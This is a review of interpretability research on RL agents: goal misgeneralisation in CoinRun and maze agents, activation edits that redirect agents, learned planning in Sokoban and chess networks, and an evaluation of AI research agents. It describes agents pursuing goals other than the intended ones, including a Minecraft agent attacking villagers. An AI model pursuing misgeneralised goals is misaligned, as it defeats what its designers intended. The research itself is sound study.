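Coins raised the agent's value estimate, but this doesn't show that the agent was after the coin, because in ordinary levels a coin always comes with a long wall. Hilton and colleagues recognised that this makes attributions ambiguous, and gave the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. It could also add nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall, which is closer to what Langosco and colleagues found in their agents. All three give the same estimates in ordinary levels but different ones when the coin is away from the wall.

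Other observations gave reason to suspect that the network hadn't learned about coins separately from their surroundings. The coin feature also responded strongly to the square indicating that the player was moving right at full speed. The background shape that the network misidentified as a coin was next to a wall, and another feature detected long walls. But these observations didn't show what the agent would do if a coin appeared in different surroundings.

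Hilton and colleagues removed features for hazards but not the one for coins. If an agent without its coin feature had still finished nearly every ordinary level, that would have suggested that it didn't need to see the coin. But the buzzsaw result shows that a second coin detector could produce the same outcome. Erasing the coin from the image would have avoided this problem. The 2020 analysis gave good reasons to ask whether the agent was following the coin, but its published results weren't enough to tell.

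The researcher Neel Nanda included this question in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks. He credited *Understanding RL Vision*, the paper by Hilton and colleagues, with significant progress and asked whether anyone could build on its techniques to predict the misgeneralisation. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) studied a related problem in networks trained to predict CoinRun's rewards, instead of agents that play it. The networks predicted rewards accurately in ordinary conditions but badly in new ones. Interpretability tools showed that the networks represented the relevant features poorly, which is a useful warning sign. The tools did not show what the networks were computing instead.

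### A villager mistaken for a tree

In CoinRun, researchers knew that the coin and the end of the level always went together, but in a larger game they have to guess which features an agent might confuse. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested one such guess on VPT, a Minecraft agent trained on 70,000 hours of human play and then with reinforcement learning. VPT normally starts by chopping down the nearest tree. Because vision networks often rely on superficial cues, the researchers thought VPT might mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk, so they placed one under some leaves. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

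Jucys and colleagues had to contrive the scene, using invisible blocks to keep the villager in place. When villagers could move, VPT sometimes attacked them but stopped once they ran away. The researchers call this behaviour goal misgeneralisation, but it is a less clear case than the moved coin, because VPT may still have been pursuing its usual goal of chopping wood and misidentified the villager, much as the CoinRun network briefly mistook a background shape for a coin.

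VPT usually assigns attacking a probability above 99.99% when a tree is right in front of it, so Jucys and colleagues tried blocking attacks whenever that probability was below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, but it got stuck trying to dig through grass and couldn't finish its task. They studied only one trained version of VPT and expect that versions trained from other random seeds might treat the villager differently.

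## A maze agent whose goal was moved by editing activations

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When they moved the cheese, the same agent went to it in some mazes and passed it by in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese. They found that changing a single number inside the network could redirect the mouse. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, and his colleagues had published many of these results in a forum post with the same title in March 2023.

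### The agent and its mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with PPO, each for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares. They range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the grid around smaller mazes. The network takes the whole maze as input and has no memory.

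The 15 networks differ in where the cheese was during training. For the first it was always in the top-right square, for the second anywhere in the top-right 2 × 2 block, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5 × 5 network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In training it learned to reach the cheese in almost every episode.

When the cheese lies outside the top-right corner, the mouse often heads for that corner anyway, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. But it also detours for cheese in places where it never found any in training. In some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one that the team used often, it stops at a dead end well below the corner. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided this was a mistake.

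### Drawing a whole policy as arrows

A video of the mouse shows only one route, and chance affects it because the agent draws each action at random from its probabilities. Mini and colleagues instead placed the mouse on every free square in turn, computed the action probabilities there, and drew them as one arrow with components

$$x = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$$

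The resulting picture is a policy vector field. Suppose the probabilities at a junction are 0.5 for up, 0.3 for right, 0.1 for left and 0.1 for down. Then x = 0.2 and y = 0.4, so the arrow points mostly up and a little to the right, with a length of about 0.45. If an edit to the network changes the probabilities to 0.1 for up and 0.7 for right and leaves the others unchanged, the new arrow is (0.6, 0).

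The team also drew the difference between the two fields, the new arrows minus the old ones. In the example this is (0.4, −0.4), which points right and down. The downward part only means that the mouse has become less likely to go up, since it is no more likely to go down than before.

An arrow also loses information, because its length is zero both when left and right each have a probability of 0.5 and when the mouse always stays put (the agent's fifth action is to do nothing). And the field gives every square the same prominence, including squares the mouse would hardly ever reach. Still, it shows at a glance where in a maze the mouse would turn towards the cheese and where it would turn away.

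### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The team chose the first fields it published because they were interesting, so they can't show how often the mouse behaves in each way. To measure this, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training corner and the route to the cheese split from the route to the top right at some point, called the "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right equally often.

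They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. With three distances as features, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back from the fitting. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese

- the further the cheese was from the top-right square in a straight line,
- the more steps it took to get from the decision square to the cheese, and
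- the further the cheese was from the decision square in a straight line.

The cheese's distance from the top right matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two factors lowers it by less than one percentage point. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese, but in another it wouldn't go two squares for cheese that was further from the top right.

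The team is most interested in the straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that had only learned to prefer earlier rewards would respond only to the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the cheese attracts the mouse when it is visually close. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, which counts in its favour, but the evidence is weak. The feature adds only 0.7 points of accuracy and is strongly correlated with the number of steps. In a second set of mazes, it did not help in some regressions. When Mini and colleagues ran the regression on 13 of the networks, the weight on this feature was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one, while the weights on the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

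The team had already been misled once by correlated features. The forum post included a fourth distance, whose effect had an unexpected sign. A reader warned that correlation can produce wrong signs, and after a closer analysis the team dropped the distance as a statistical artefact.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first edit was also the first idea they tried. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a layer about halfway through:

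$$v_{\text{cheese}} = a(\text{maze with cheese}) - a(\text{maze without cheese})$$

The mouse is at the start in both runs. The researchers then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. Suppose the layer had three activations, (4, 1, 2) with the cheese and (1, 1, 3) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). If the activations at a later square are (5, 2, 0), the edit changes them to (2, 2, 1), and the rest of the network uses these new values. The edit is guaranteed to give the same result as removing the cheese only at the starting square.

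Across 100 mazes, the edit lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually went to the top right instead, and navigated just as competently. When the team added random numbers of similar size to the activations, the arrows became incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance alone.

Turner first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. The vector should also have worked in other mazes, but a vector from one maze usually did nothing in another. Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the image. This explains why adding it has little effect, since the network already detects the cheese. It also predicts that a vector will work in a different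 maze if the cheese is in the same place, and vectors did transfer when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

If Grietzer's idea were a complete explanation, subtracting the vector would always have the same effect as removing the cheese. The two changes produced practically identical fields in several mazes, but different ones in at least one. The edit therefore mostly resembles the one that made a CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws. One reader of the post pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would trivially erase it, and expected the same at any layer that is still decoding the image. The layer at which subtraction stops working would then show where the network starts to plan its moves.

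### Channels that follow the cheese

The edited layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze, or 32,768 activations in total. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that did this.

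To test whether these channels pass on only the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If only the position matters, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

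In another test, on 30 mazes, they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. If they carried only its position, the 0.88% should be close to zero, but it is about 70% of the 1.26%. Mini and colleagues accept that this result is weaker than their hypothesis implies. They suspect that they picked channels with large effects of every kind, and that averaging over all squares hides big changes at a few important ones. The decision-square figures support the second explanation. "Cheese-tracking" describes these channels well enough, but they also carry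 something else that affects the mouse's behaviour.

### Sending the mouse somewhere else

If the mouse goes where channel 55 is positive, an artificial positive value should attract it. Mini and colleagues set one activation in this channel to 5.5, roughly nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, but this didn't work in some mazes or for some target locations.

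To measure this, they took the shortest route from the start to each target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where t is the number of steps and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the correct action at step i. The root makes short and long routes comparable, but the result isn't a success rate. If a route has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mouse will walk straight to the target only 7% of the time, but the score is 0.52.

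In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.695 would mean about a 3% chance of walking the route without a wrong move, though the averages mix squares that are easy to target with squares that are nearly impossible.

The edit worked less well the farther the target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner. With seven channels edited, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that route, under 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, and about 0.2 for the most distant squares. The unedited mouse rarely visits distant squares either, and the edit raised the score at every distance. When a reader asked how often the mouse could be sent to the far corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right,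 but said he hadn't measured it.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they haven't found. That is plausible, but some of the gap could also be because a single inflated activation only crudely imitates what real cheese produces in these channels.

### Several goals, one rule or a false belief

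Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals, which take effect in different circumstances. This agrees with shard theory, the idea that reinforcement learning gives an agent a collection of drives, each triggered by situations similar to those in which it earned reward. The agent sometimes leaves the cheese behind and sometimes makes detours from its route to the corner, so the simplest alternatives, that it wants only the cheese or only the corner, are wrong. Turner adds that going to the corner could not have been enough in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. Going to the corner was enough for the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, and that network ignores cheese everywhere else.

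The single rule "go up and to the right, and turn towards the cheese when it is near" also explains much of this, and it would have worked well in training. The regression can't exclude it, because any rule that involves distance makes the mouse's choice predictable from distances. The rule does need an addition, because even at the same distance from the mouse, cheese attracts the mouse less when the cheese is far from the top right. But the account with several goals didn't predict the dead end where the mouse sometimes stops, and it becomes very hard to refute if researchers may add another goal for every exception.

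Changing one goal without affecting the other would distinguish between the two accounts. Turner reported an apparent case of this. He compared activations in an ordinary maze with those in a copy where he had opened a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding the difference, the "top-right vector", made the mouse go to the top-right corner, even in the maze where it normally stops at the dead end. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

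Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of going to the corner. It might instead make the network respond as though there were an open path to the corner, just as the cheese vector makes it respond as though the cheese were absent. Two of Turner's observations fit this second explanation better. Subtracting the top-right vector did nothing, which makes sense if an ordinary maze has no such path to hide. And a vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the grid, so their top-right corner is there too.

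A reader of the forum post raised a similar objection about channel 55, asking why it should be called part of the agent's motivation when it could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of parts that don't look like motivation on their own, and that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. Grietzer answered that different channels seem to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under somewhat different conditions. The reader accepted Turner's first point but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent that made complicated plans.

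The objection is sound. To show that it had edited a goal, the team would have to change how the mouse responds to cheese that the network still locates correctly. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly hides the cheese from the network, and editing channel 55 mostly makes the network locate it somewhere else. Both edits show that the network uses these activations to decide where to go, which is a stronger result than any saliency map could give. The edits moved the agent's goal in the sense that they moved its target, but they don't explain why it pursues that target in some mazes and not others.

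### Forecasts and later work

Before publishing the results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which listed questions about the agent's behaviour and its network. Four readers estimated the chance that the network had a single objective it planned towards, giving 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. One of them gave a 12% chance that an edit could change where the agent goes without harming its ability to solve mazes, excluding edits that only changed where it perceived the cheese. The channel 55 result fits that exception fairly well.

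The team predicted some of its findings and reached others by searching. Turner expected the straight-line effect. He also had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he forgot to write it down before trying. The team found the 11 channels by looking through all 128, and adjusted the strength of the edits until they worked well. Turner had looked for other vectors in January and failed. When he tried the top-right vector, he gave it a 30% chance of working.

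Turner made his clearest forecast about the other 14 networks, which he had avoided looking at. He gave an 80% chance that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them. The subtraction worked in all the networks that go out of their way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 network and less clean for the 14 × 14 one. This shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one network. But Turner judged the results by eye, and all the networks have the same design and come from the same laboratory. He also forecast that similar vectors would work in language models, and claimed this as a success after researchers began to steer such models in the same way.

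Later work examined how the network uses information about the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) describes channels in the last convolutional layer that each seem to represent a direction, such as "up" or "right". These channels indicate the way to the cheese when it is in the training corner, but often indicate the way to the top right when it is elsewhere. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) used probes and found that every layer encodes whether there is cheese in the maze, but that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour only in parts of the maze. Together with the findings on the 11 channels, this suggests that the network has usually detected the cheese when the mouse passes it by, and that this information loses its influence somewhere in the later layers.

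The Heist study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended the work to a game where the agent collects several objects. It found that strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects. It did not find a specialised channel for each target. A researcher who looked only for channels with positive activations at a target, like channel 55, could have missed these negative activations.

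## A Sokoban agent that forms plans it was never told to make

Mini and colleagues redirected a maze agent by changing where its network located the cheese, but they didn't find out how the network works out a route. Researchers have learned more about how agents plan routes in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Two teams found planned routes in the memory of Sokoban agents and changed what the agents did by editing those routes. One of the teams also traced many of the weights that build the routes.

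### The puzzle and the agent

The Sokoban levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and some walls in a playing area of 8 × 8 squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull it. A box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable, so it helps to look many moves ahead.

Programs that look ahead usually have a model of the game, which predicts the result of each move, and a search procedure that tries out moves in the model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent that had neither. It learned from rewards alone, with 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step.

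The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. The usual version has three layers with 32 channels each, so each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square mainly from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Before every move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation.

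Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, learn from relatively few examples, and do better with more time to think. Their agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for the best network with planning built into its design. With seven boxes instead of four, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5%. When they trained it on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

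Giving trained agents extra thinking time, by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each episode, improved their performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. It did not improve the performance of a simpler recurrent network.

We would expect these results from a planner, but a network that had learned many good rules of thumb could also produce them. Extra time could help such a network too, because information spreads across the board mostly one square per update, and a rule that depends on a distant wall can't apply until information about that wall arrives.

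### Reading a plan from the agent's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and looked for plans inside it. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

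- the agent's approach direction, which is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, and
- the box's push direction, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

For each concept, a square has one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole episodes and labelled the squares afterwards. They used 3,000 episodes to train linear probes and another 1,000 to test them.

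A linear probe has one vector of weights w_k for each label k. It multiplies this vector by the activations g at a square to get a score, and chooses the label with the highest score:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

Suppose there are only two activations, g = (2, 1), and two labels, with w_up = (1, 0) and w_never = (−1, 2). The score for "up" is 2 and the score for "never" is 0, so the probe predicts "up". Training by logistic regression adjusts w_up and w_never to make the correct labels more probable.

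The real probes read 32 activations and choose among five labels, so they have 160 weights. Their small size matters because a large enough probe might learn to solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the agent.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here because the agent never visits many of the squares. If 80% of squares had the label "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 80% accurate. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each label, they combine precision P, the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and recall R, the share of squares with that label that the probe finds:

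$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They then average the scores for the five labels, giving each label the same weight. The probe that always answers "never" would score 0.89 for that label and 0 for the other four, averaging 0.18.

The baseline probes were trained on the board itself instead of the agent's memory. The memory probes did far better for both concepts in all three layers. Adding the surrounding 3 × 3 block to the input helped the baseline probes considerably but hardly helped the memory probes. This suggests that the agent stores the plan for a square at that square's position in its memory.

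The baseline uses at most nine squares, while the agent's memory at a single square can contain information from far across the board, which could explain some of the gap. Copies of the agent from early in training are a better control because their networks have the same design. The probes did worse on these copies, so at least some of the information they detect in the trained agent comes from learning.

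When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some of the routes changed within a few ticks. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box and target, but soon switched to a longer route. In other levels, the agent initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then chose a different target for one of them. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of an episode, the plan went around it. These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they don't show how reliably the agent corrects its plans.

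For a broader measurement, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. Because the probes are scored against what the agent later does, the rise shows that the agent was settling on a plan. Bush and colleagues take it to mean that the plan was getting better, but the scores don't measure the plan's quality. The evidence that the plans improve is that agents solve more levels when they have this extra time.

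### From decodable to used

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. The maze agent, for example, detected cheese that had no effect on its route. Information about future moves is particularly hard to interpret, because an agent's moves can be predictable even if it doesn't plan. If it always walks to the end of a corridor, its current position is enough to predict its next several moves.

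Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. They used the probe's own vectors, adding the vector for a label to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In the example above, adding w_never changes the activations from (2, 1) to (1, 3). The score for "up" is now 1 and the score for "never" is 5, so the probe outputs "never". The test is whether the agent also behaves as though it no longer planned to use that square.

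They made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Normally it takes the shorter way. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size:

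| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied enormously between sets. Disturbing the short route is probably sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked and the probe's vectors worked four times out of five. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, although they had added a direction only at the start of that route.

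This is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes decode. Bush and colleagues also found that the concepts became decodable at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. That is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### How a plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read another DRC agent's plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and concluded that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store parts of routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

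Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the agent store two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box right across it now and another box down across it later. The push direction that Bush and colleagues probe for covers only the next push, so their probes would miss the second plan.

To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

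They also tried to make the agent take a different next move, and compared editing channels with adding probe vectors:

| What they edited | Success with channels | Success with probe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They conclude that probes find a representation that is predictive rather than causal, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion is too strong for box movements, where the probes did almost as well. The result for agent movements supports it better, though Bush and colleagues' vectors for the agent's path worked over 90% of the time in an easier test, where the agent had a second good route to switch to.

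Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could look at the weights between them to see how it develops. Weights from the input first mark squares beside the boxes and targets. Other weights, the "plan extension kernels", then lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The table shows a simplified "box right" channel for a box on square 1 and a target on square 7:

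| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two fragments meet after two updates, and the box has a complete route. Bush and colleagues had already suspected such a two-way search from watching the arrows. Leaving out the details of the recurrent network, each update of the value h at square x is roughly

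$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h(x) + a\,h(x-1) + b\,h(x+1) + e(x)$$

where a and b are the forward and backward weights and e(x) is a signal from whatever is on the square. At targets and walls this signal is negative, which stops the route from running past them. Separate, weaker weights connect channels for different directions and let a route turn a corner. Since they are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something is in the way.

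Other channels turn the box's route into a route for the agent, pick out the move at the agent's current square, and pass it to the output.

### How the agent drops a dead end

The same weights can also remove part of a route. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and a square on the route has a value of 1. The square before it also has a value of 1, but the next square is a wall with a value of −3. The middle square's new value is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it drops out of the route. If the wall's signal is strong enough, the negative values keep spreading back along the route.

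Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a level where the search ran backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction and weakened the first choice, so the other branch could grow and connect with the route from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the agent kept the dead-end branch and planned a route straight through the wall.

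They repeated this edit at similar moments in 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store later moves, but in only 48.9% for those that store the next few moves. They point out that negative values have other uses in the second group, where channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. This suppression normally leaves only one route active for each box. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both active.

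The route edits show that the agent follows the plan in its memory, but another part of the network could have produced that plan. Changing the values at a wall or cutting the connections between directions gives evidence about how the plan is made, because it disrupts that process and the plan then goes wrong in the way the explanation predicts.

The explanation also led to a fix. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and failed on some much larger ones because the values faded along long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level it had failed before. A larger increase could trap the search in a loop.

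Bush and colleagues' definition also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. The agent rejects blocked routes, but it doesn't seem to compare the lengths of open ones. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two short, it chose the shorter. It apparently takes whichever route connects first with a strong enough signal. This is usually the shorter one, because shorter routes take fewer updates to complete.

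Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They also argue that its goal differs slightly from its training reward, which penalises every step. The evidence for a search is strong, but the evidence for a different goal is weaker, because taking the first route to connect could simply be a way to find short routes with little computation.

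Four more agents trained from other seeds have similar path channels and extension weights. But 21 channels in the main agent remain unexplained, as does how it decides when to switch between boxes. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes its plan for no apparent reason.

The network's design may also favour this kind of planning, since its memory is a map of the board and its weights connect neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network, a ResNet, and preliminary evidence in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but both networks still process a grid with local connections. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without such a map.

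### Look-ahead in a chess network

Similar evidence comes from chess, where researchers had already used probes to find human concepts in AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search and found that activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. A follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025), reported signs of look-ahead up to seven moves, though this depended heavily on the position, and evidence that the network considers several lines. As in Sokoban, interventions support the claim that the network uses information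 about future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues have largely explained at the level of weights how a Sokoban agent builds and rejects routes, but nobody has done this for whole lines of play in Leela. Leela's network also learned to predict the moves that a search program preferred, whereas the Sokoban agents never saw search results.

### AI systems given the same problem

In October 2026, Du and Chung used the planning findings to test AI systems as researchers in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They gave the systems a trained Sokoban agent, but no internet access, and asked whether the agent forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' main findings into 11 items and counted how many appeared, with evidence, in the systems' final reports.

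Du and Chung's own system, Station, has six AI agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 items, or 75.8%. Another system, Codex Multiagent-v2, recovered 6.1%, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Du and Chung found that these systems often chose unsuitable quantities to probe for early on, which held back their later work.

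Station did better on probing than on interventions or explaining how the plan develops. It didn't discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. When Du and Chung removed two features meant to stop the AI agents from abandoning difficult questions too early, the score fell to 57.9%.

Bush and colleagues' paper came out in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. Recall alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the other systems used some of the same models and recovered little, and Station missed the two-way search, which the paper's abstract mentions. A bigger problem is that several items describe the paper's methods. One requires a probe that reads a small area of the board, and another requires an intervention that uses the probe's vectors. A system that discovered path channels and read them directly could miss both points even if it explained the agent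 better.

An author of the Sokoban paper judged six of the reports without seeing the automatic scores or knowing which system had written each report, and agreed with the automatic scores on 64 of 66 items. Chung co-wrote the Sokoban paper, so this check is not fully independent. One of the paper's authors also rated 24 of Station's research proposals that went beyond the original findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

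## Foraging agents studied with the methods of animal neuroscience

Researchers who studied Sokoban agents knew roughly what a plan would look like, since a player can only solve a level by moving every box to a target. It is less clear what to look for in an agent that has to stay alive in a large landscape, because it can succeed in many ways. Biologists who study foraging animals face the same problem. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applies the biologists' methods to agents that search for food and water in a simulated world called ForageWorld, and concludes that these agents plan ahead although nobody trained them to. The methods revealed a good deal about the agents' behavior, but the evidence for planning is much weaker than in Sokoban.

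### Many ways to earn the same reward

In a follow-up post with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) argue that reward curves are not enough. In a simple game like Pong, they say, only one strategy earns a high score, so a high score implies that the agent can return the ball. In a complex task, many strategies score well, so the score doesn't show which one the agent uses.

The researchers' point about complex tasks is convincing, but they trust scores too much in simple tasks. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents stopped catching the ball when the opponent became invisible, so even Pong allows more than one strategy.

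They propose a "behaviour-first" analysis instead, in which a researcher first describes what the agent does over long periods, then looks for what in the network might explain it. They take this approach from neuroscientists who argue that recordings of neurons are hard to interpret without a careful account of what the animal was doing.

### ForageWorld and its agent

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a fast survival game for testing agents. The arena is a grid of 96 × 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena, so it has to remember where it found things. It eats cows, which appear at fixed places and wander off, and if it keeps eating in one patch, the cows there eventually run out. It drinks from lakes, which never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they can see it, and the agent can't move while it sleeps. Each episode takes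 place in a new arena and ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 steps.

The agent has levels of health, food, drink and energy. Its reward at each step depends on whether each level is above 5, half the maximum. If x₁ to x₄ are the four levels at step t, the reward is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \operatorname{sign}(x_i - 5)\right)$$

The sign function is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so the reward is 0.5 when all four levels are high. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent earns a positive reward only in this case, but their formula gives 0.3 with one level low and 0.1 with two, and becomes negative only once three are low. An agent can therefore neglect two of its needs for a while and still earn a positive reward, so more strategies score reasonably well.

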